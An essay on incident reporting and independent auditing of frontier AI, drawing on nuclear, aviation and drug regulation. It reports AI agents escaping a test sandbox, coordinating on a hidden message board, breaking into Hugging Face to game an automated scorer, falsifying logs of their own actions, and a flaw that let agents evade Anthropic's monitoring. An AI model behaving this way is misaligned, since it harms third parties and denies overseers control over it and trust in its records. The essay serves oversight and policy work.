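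- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last kind can be a near miss. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers but nobody was hurt, the incident would not count as a loss of control under the third heading.

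According to the statute's text as reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't have to include the cause or the remedy, which take up much of a nuclear plant's report. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but the state must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for reporting instead of 15 days.

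The EU's reporting duty is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks Washington to lead a global AI standards push*). It allows ten days after a death and two after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and it must send updates until it has resolved the problem.

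In September 2026, OpenAI filed a report under Article 55 after its agents had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and posted there about 18,000 times. That same month, it called for shared international rules on which incidents developers should report. Constantin says OpenAI was asking for a rule it had already obeyed. This is a little unfair, since an EU rule can't create a common definition for the United States, but OpenAI's filing does show that such a rule is workable.

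### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose the attack, announcing on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems using more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models had escaped from an isolated environment and searched for the test's solutions.

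OpenAI also wrote on 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the company's technical report of 26 August, the break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems on 19 July, and the company connected this to Hugging Face the next day. A reader of the July statement could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack itself, though the statement did label its findings preliminary and credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems.

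The August report also revealed several earlier warnings. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team saw agents using the message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

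OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. None of them appeared in its statement of 21 July. It may not have pieced them together by then, but readers had to wait another five weeks to learn that the attack followed weeks of warnings. (It had told a security conference on 5 August that the activity began in May.)

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations found about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also corrected the earlier account of the agents' motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task in the test, but they had no way to get the automated scorer to pass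 their answers as proper solutions. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they tampered with the logs of their own actions.

This correction is relevant to whether OpenAI had to report the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood published the evidence of log-tampering 16 days later. Agents that falsify records of their actions come much closer to SB 53's fourth heading than agents that only steal answers. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were deceiving a scoring program rather than the company, or that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the definitions in California, New York and Illinois and found it "far from clear"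 that the breach met any of them.

The outside analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents and that Hugging Face's post-mortem contained more technical evidence.

OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic by leading it to discover its own three break-ins. The earliest was in April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

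### What the older rules would have required

No older rule was written for agents in a test environment, so any comparison requires some interpretation. The table treats the isolated environment as a safety barrier and the attack as the accident.

| Rule | Event that would start the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: telephone call within 8 hours | A team sees agents going online without permission, about 26 May | The same day or the next |
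| Nuclear: written report within 60 days | The same | About 25 July |
| Aircraft manufacturer: 24 hours after confirming a listed defect | Responders find that agents control the shared service, 5 July | 6 July |
| Medical device: 30 days for a dangerous malfunction | The same | 4 August |
| Drug trial: 15 days for a serious, unexpected reaction | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, 20 July | 4 August |
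| Annex 13: independent preliminary report within 30 days | The attack ends, 13 July | 12 August |
| EU Code of Practice: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, 20 July | 25 July |
| SB 53: 15 days | None, according to the state | No report |

OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, sooner than most of these rules would have required, but eight weeks after the first warning. The nuclear rule would have helped most because it requires a report when a barrier fails, even if no harm follows. Under that rule, the NRC would have known more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and could have asked why the tests were continuing.

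That assumes the team that saw the activity in May understood it. All of these deadlines start when the company learns something, and a company with poor monitoring learns less. On 27 June the responders had most of the facts and still let the test continue. A reporting rule would have helped only if it had required them to report any agent that got past its isolation, however dangerous they thought it was.

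Nobody had been harmed, so the drug-trial rule would not have required anyone to report any of the early warnings. The Annex 13 investigation would also have come after the attack, but OpenAI would not have chosen the investigators or the dates they examined.

### Eighty incidents, 27 disclosed

In its November complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the number as 28. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes all 80 as undisclosed. That can't be right if, as he writes, they include the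 attack on Hugging Face, which had been disclosed.

In its public reply, OpenAI said the suit singles it out over an industry-wide problem, but didn't dispute the count or explain the gap. Mills adds that on the day of the suit, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. That may help with future incidents, but the announcement gave no information about the 50 or so that the public hasn't heard about.

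There are innocent explanations. Some incidents may have been trivial, some may have been repeats of one problem, and OpenAI may still have been investigating others. OpenAI also had no general duty to publish them. SB 53 reports go to the state in confidence, and most of the 80 incidents probably fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

By the measure Hazell and Shakir used for side effects, about two thirds of the incidents went unreported, compared with 94% in medicine. The comparison is too favourable to OpenAI, because doctors often fail to recognise a side effect, whereas OpenAI had already identified these incidents when it told the state about them. The number it has failed to detect is unknown, but the total is probably higher than 80, since its agents spent two months on the German wiki.

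The incident count also lacks a denominator. OpenAI's August report describes a review of millions of training and test runs. Eighty incidents in a million runs would be one in 12,500, but nobody outside the company can tell whether a million is the right number to use. A rate would also count an agent that opened a forbidden web page the same as one that entered a government database. A short public entry for each incident, with its cause and consequences, would be more useful than a better total.

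### Carrying the older systems over to AI

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems both help people learn from failures and hold companies responsible for them. A company that expects a fine for what it reports will report less. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems, with the learning system run by an agency that can't punish anyone. They also want more kinds of people to be able to report. Pesticide incidents, for instance, reach American authorities through farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on volunteers and often lack the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat.

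California's suit against OpenAI shows how the two aims conflict. The complaint includes OpenAI's own count of incidents, so developers are unlikely to volunteer reports of near misses to the attorney general.

Aviation's approach would be to offer immunity for reported incidents but not for accidents. If OpenAI had reported the escapes of late May to a neutral body within ten days, it could have had immunity for them, but not for the attack on Hugging Face. One difficulty is that such reports would be hard to make anonymous. Removing a pilot's name usually hides who made the report because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but only a handful of companies could have reported hundreds of agents conspiring on a secret message board.

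But NASA's system takes reports from individuals, and this may be the feature most worth copying. On 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen agents using it in May. Under a system like NASA's, a member of that team could have reported it to someone outside OpenAI without first convincing a manager that it mattered.

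## Independent access to the underlying record

A document that omits a bad result looks the same as one written when there was no bad result, as FENOC's letters about Davis-Besse showed. Someone outside the company therefore has to see the material behind the document. Medicine, nuclear power and aviation each arrange this access differently, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves who gets it.

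| | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulators | Full study reports; in the US, also data on each patient | Drug companies, through fees, and taxpayers | The law names the regulator | The regulator's reviews; in Europe, many of the study reports |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The plant, its staff and its records | The NRC, which charges plant owners | The NRC | Regular inspection reports |
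| Aviation's delegated certification | The manufacturer's designs, analyses and tests | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, with FAA approval | Very little |
| Outside testers of AI | Usually the model, occasionally internal records | Charities, governments or the developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the agreement with the developer allows |

### Tamiflu and the clinical study reports

After a drug trial, the company writes a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages. It contains the protocol, the analysis plan, blank copies of the forms that doctors filled in, and detailed results. The FDA also gets each patient's data, whereas the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally worked from the reports and began a pilot with patient-level data only in 2022.

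IQWiG, a German institute that assesses drugs, checked whether different types of document gave 12 basic facts about a trial, such as its main outcome and side effects. Study reports were complete on 90% of these facts, registry entries on 51% and journal articles on 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

The missing half can change a conclusion, as it did with Roche's flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir). Governments stockpiled the drug in case of a pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. Britain alone spent £424 million. That belief depended largely on a 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials. In those trials, 4.6% of flu patients on Tamiflu developed a chest complication that needed antibiotics, compared with 10.3% on a placebo. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according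 to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, relied on that article in 2006. Three years later a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the reviewers had not seen the eight unpublished trials. The reviewers asked Roche for the data, but Roche declined at first and then sent only a selection of files. The reviewers warned that their earlier finding "may be unreliable". In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) describe their failed attempts to get the full reports from the company. The EMA supplied parts of some reports, and Roche handed over the full set in 2013.

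The reviewers' new analysis, published in 2014, used the full reports of 20 Tamiflu trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no clear effect on hospital admissions, and it made more people vomit. It seemed to prevent pneumonia in about one patient in 100, but none of the trials had defined pneumonia, and many had counted cases that patients reported themselves, without X-ray confirmation. In the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the benefit was no longer statistically significant, which readers could not have worked out from the 2003 article.

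Access to the full record did not end the argument over Tamiflu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by Roche, which also found that the drug shortened symptoms by about a day, but only in patients who actually had flu. Those patients also had fewer chest complications and hospital admissions. The Cochrane reviewers had counted everyone treated, because doctors often prescribe the drug without waiting for a test. The two sides were now arguing about which patients to count, a dispute that an outsider could follow.

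Regulators had also disagreed. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* points out that the EMA's product information said Tamiflu reduced complications. The drug's American label, however, states that nobody has shown that it prevents serious bacterial complications. A single regulator's reading can therefore be wrong, which is a good reason to publish the reports as well.

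The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing study reports for newly assessed drugs in 2016. The drug company proposes redactions and the agency decides whether to accept them. Apart from reports on Covid products, publication stopped in 2018, when the agency was moving from London to Amsterdam, and restarted only in 2023. For an AI test, the closest equivalent to these reports would be the full transcripts, the grader's instructions and a log of every run.

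### Resident inspectors and delegated engineers

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) takes the nuclear industry's resident inspectors as one model for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each plant. The owner must give them an office and the same access as regular employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors must leave the plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

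The NRC had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant while acid was corroding its reactor head. The inspectors knew that boric acid and rust kept clogging filters inside the containment building, but the agency did not trace the material to its source. Permanent access gave the NRC clues to the corrosion, but someone still had to recognize what they meant.

Aviation relies much more on the company. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the design better than any visiting official could, but they depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and promotions. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees at Boeing. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived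 undue pressure, according to the House committee that investigated the MAX.

The 2020 Act kept this system but requires the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and assign its own specialists to advise them. Supervisors who interfere with the employees' work can face civil penalties. The FAA also may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. An assumption of this kind was wrong in the case of the MAX.

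An expert panel required by the Act reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that the company had reorganised the management of these employees, which made retaliation against them harder but not impossible.

### Outside testers of AI

Most published AI testing resembles the aviation system without the FAA. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. A few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of them.

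Government institutes also test some models before release. OpenAI gave early versions of its o3 model to the American and British institutes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). Governments can bring in experts with security clearance, which helps with weapons questions, but they may not publish much. Marcus complains in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that almost nobody knows what is in the American framework for vetting frontier models. A records request by Protect Democracy produced 132 pages, which he thinks revealed very little.

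Private testers usually work under a contract. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's terms in 2025. Testers could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model, but they needed approval to publish anything based on earlier access. Testers also have little time. METR, for example, had only ten business days with Opus 5.5.

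Testing a model from outside also can't show how the company supervises it. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the monitoring of its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws METR found. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting removed the label, so an agent could have avoided the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

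### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation after the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of outsiders examining an AI developer's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

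The extra days gave the investigators a much fuller record. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they criticised the gaps, OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of ordinary safety tests could similarly pick runs at random from a computing bill and ask to see the results.

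OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions about how the agents had behaved. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. The investigators could not query the main model involved or take data directly from OpenAI's systems.

The investigators also couldn't read everything they received, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified some of the records, so investigators have to check that the records are accurate as well as checking the company's account of them.

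### What an attestation covers

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. Readers normally can't tell whether such cuts removed the main finding.

METR therefore stated on the first page of its report that, except where the text noted otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar attestation for withheld hazardous details, but theirs covers the developer's own report rather than an outsider's.

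The statement is useful because METR could have refused to make it. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important without acknowledgement, METR could have said so on the first page. But the statement covers only what OpenAI cut from the report, not records the investigators never saw or questions they had agreed not to ask.

Suppose an outside laboratory sees every transcript from Heron's 200 standard requests. It could truthfully attest that the company withheld nothing important about that test. But if the agreement excluded long conversations, the attestation would not reveal the 31 failures. The signer should therefore state what it asked for, what the company refused and who set the scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which would help readers distinguish a brief check from a deep one.

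Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised outside reviewers continuing access, with desks and company laptops. Under the terms he proposes, the company could redact material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but it could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. These terms are closer to the EMA's rules than OpenAI's were, although at the EMA the regulator decides whether a redaction is justified. If the company decides instead, it could treat a great deal as commercially sensitive.

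### Whether companies act on the findings

An inspection does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that AI companies respond to these evaluations. It draws 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

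They classed 211 of these as adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. They found none for 154, or 86%. Forty of the 211 findings had some documented effect on government policy, and only one led to binding action.

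A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the tester, counts as not having responded, so the 86% doesn't mean that companies ignored 154 dangers. Anthropic, for example, acted quickly on some of METR's serious findings about its monitoring, but might not have mentioned those fixes if METR hadn't published. Someone also had to judge which responses were proportionate. Stephen Casper, the study's first author, co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so he already favoured closer outside scrutiny.

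Even so, the result shows a serious weakness in the present arrangement, because the public can't tell whether a problem has been fixed or neglected. A nuclear plant that receives a notice of violation normally has to reply in writing with the cause, the correction and the date by which it will comply. Charnock and colleagues want AI developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and to report on their progress. This would cost much less than the inspection itself.

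### Security, cost and scarce expertise

Developers rightly worry that outsiders could leak trade secrets or give hackers a way in, particularly if a tester's own computers hold credentials for an unreleased model. Having testers work at the developer's offices can reduce this risk. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. European bank inspectors work in a locked room and can read the bank's systems without changing them. AI developers could copy both practices.

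Legal risk is harder to deal with. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an AI evaluator's notes. If inspections are voluntary, only the developers that invite them take on this risk, which is a better reason to make inspections compulsory than to avoid them.

The $400,000 in credits shows a thorough investigation isn't cheap, even before salaries. But that is a small sum for a leading developer, and OpenAI has said the Hugging Face incident itself caused great cost and delays to its research. For a small company with a less dangerous model, a permanent team of inspectors would be excessive.

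Independent expertise is scarcer than money, because the people who understand frontier models best often work for developers, used to, or would like to. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. The AI field could adopt a similar rule, but it would make evaluators harder to recruit. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard is too weak, because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

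### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Bak-Coleman also argues that no such standard can remove the influence of future access. An evaluator who takes no money may still soften a report to be invited again. METR lists 15 evaluations of AI models, and it did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If an American developer refused to cooperate, METR could still test the developer's public product, but it could not examine unreleased models or internal records.

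METR acknowledges this pressure in a footnote to the Hugging Face report, writing that its work depends on good relationships with companies. While editing the report and negotiating redactions, the investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their judgement calls. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission makes the report more trustworthy, but it also confirms that refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent.

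*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares evaluators who depend on developers' money to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. The NRC also gets most of its money from the companies it inspects, but a plant owner can't withhold the fee or choose a friendlier inspector. Independence seems to depend more on who controls the payment and appointment than on where the money comes from.

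An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with it, but lets them choose the auditor. In Europe, the AI Office can appoint its own experts in some circumstances. A regulator could go further by assigning evaluators to every large developer and recovering the cost through a fee, as the NRC does. Developers could then no longer reject an evaluator for writing a harsh report, although the regulator would still have to recruit from the same small group of experts.
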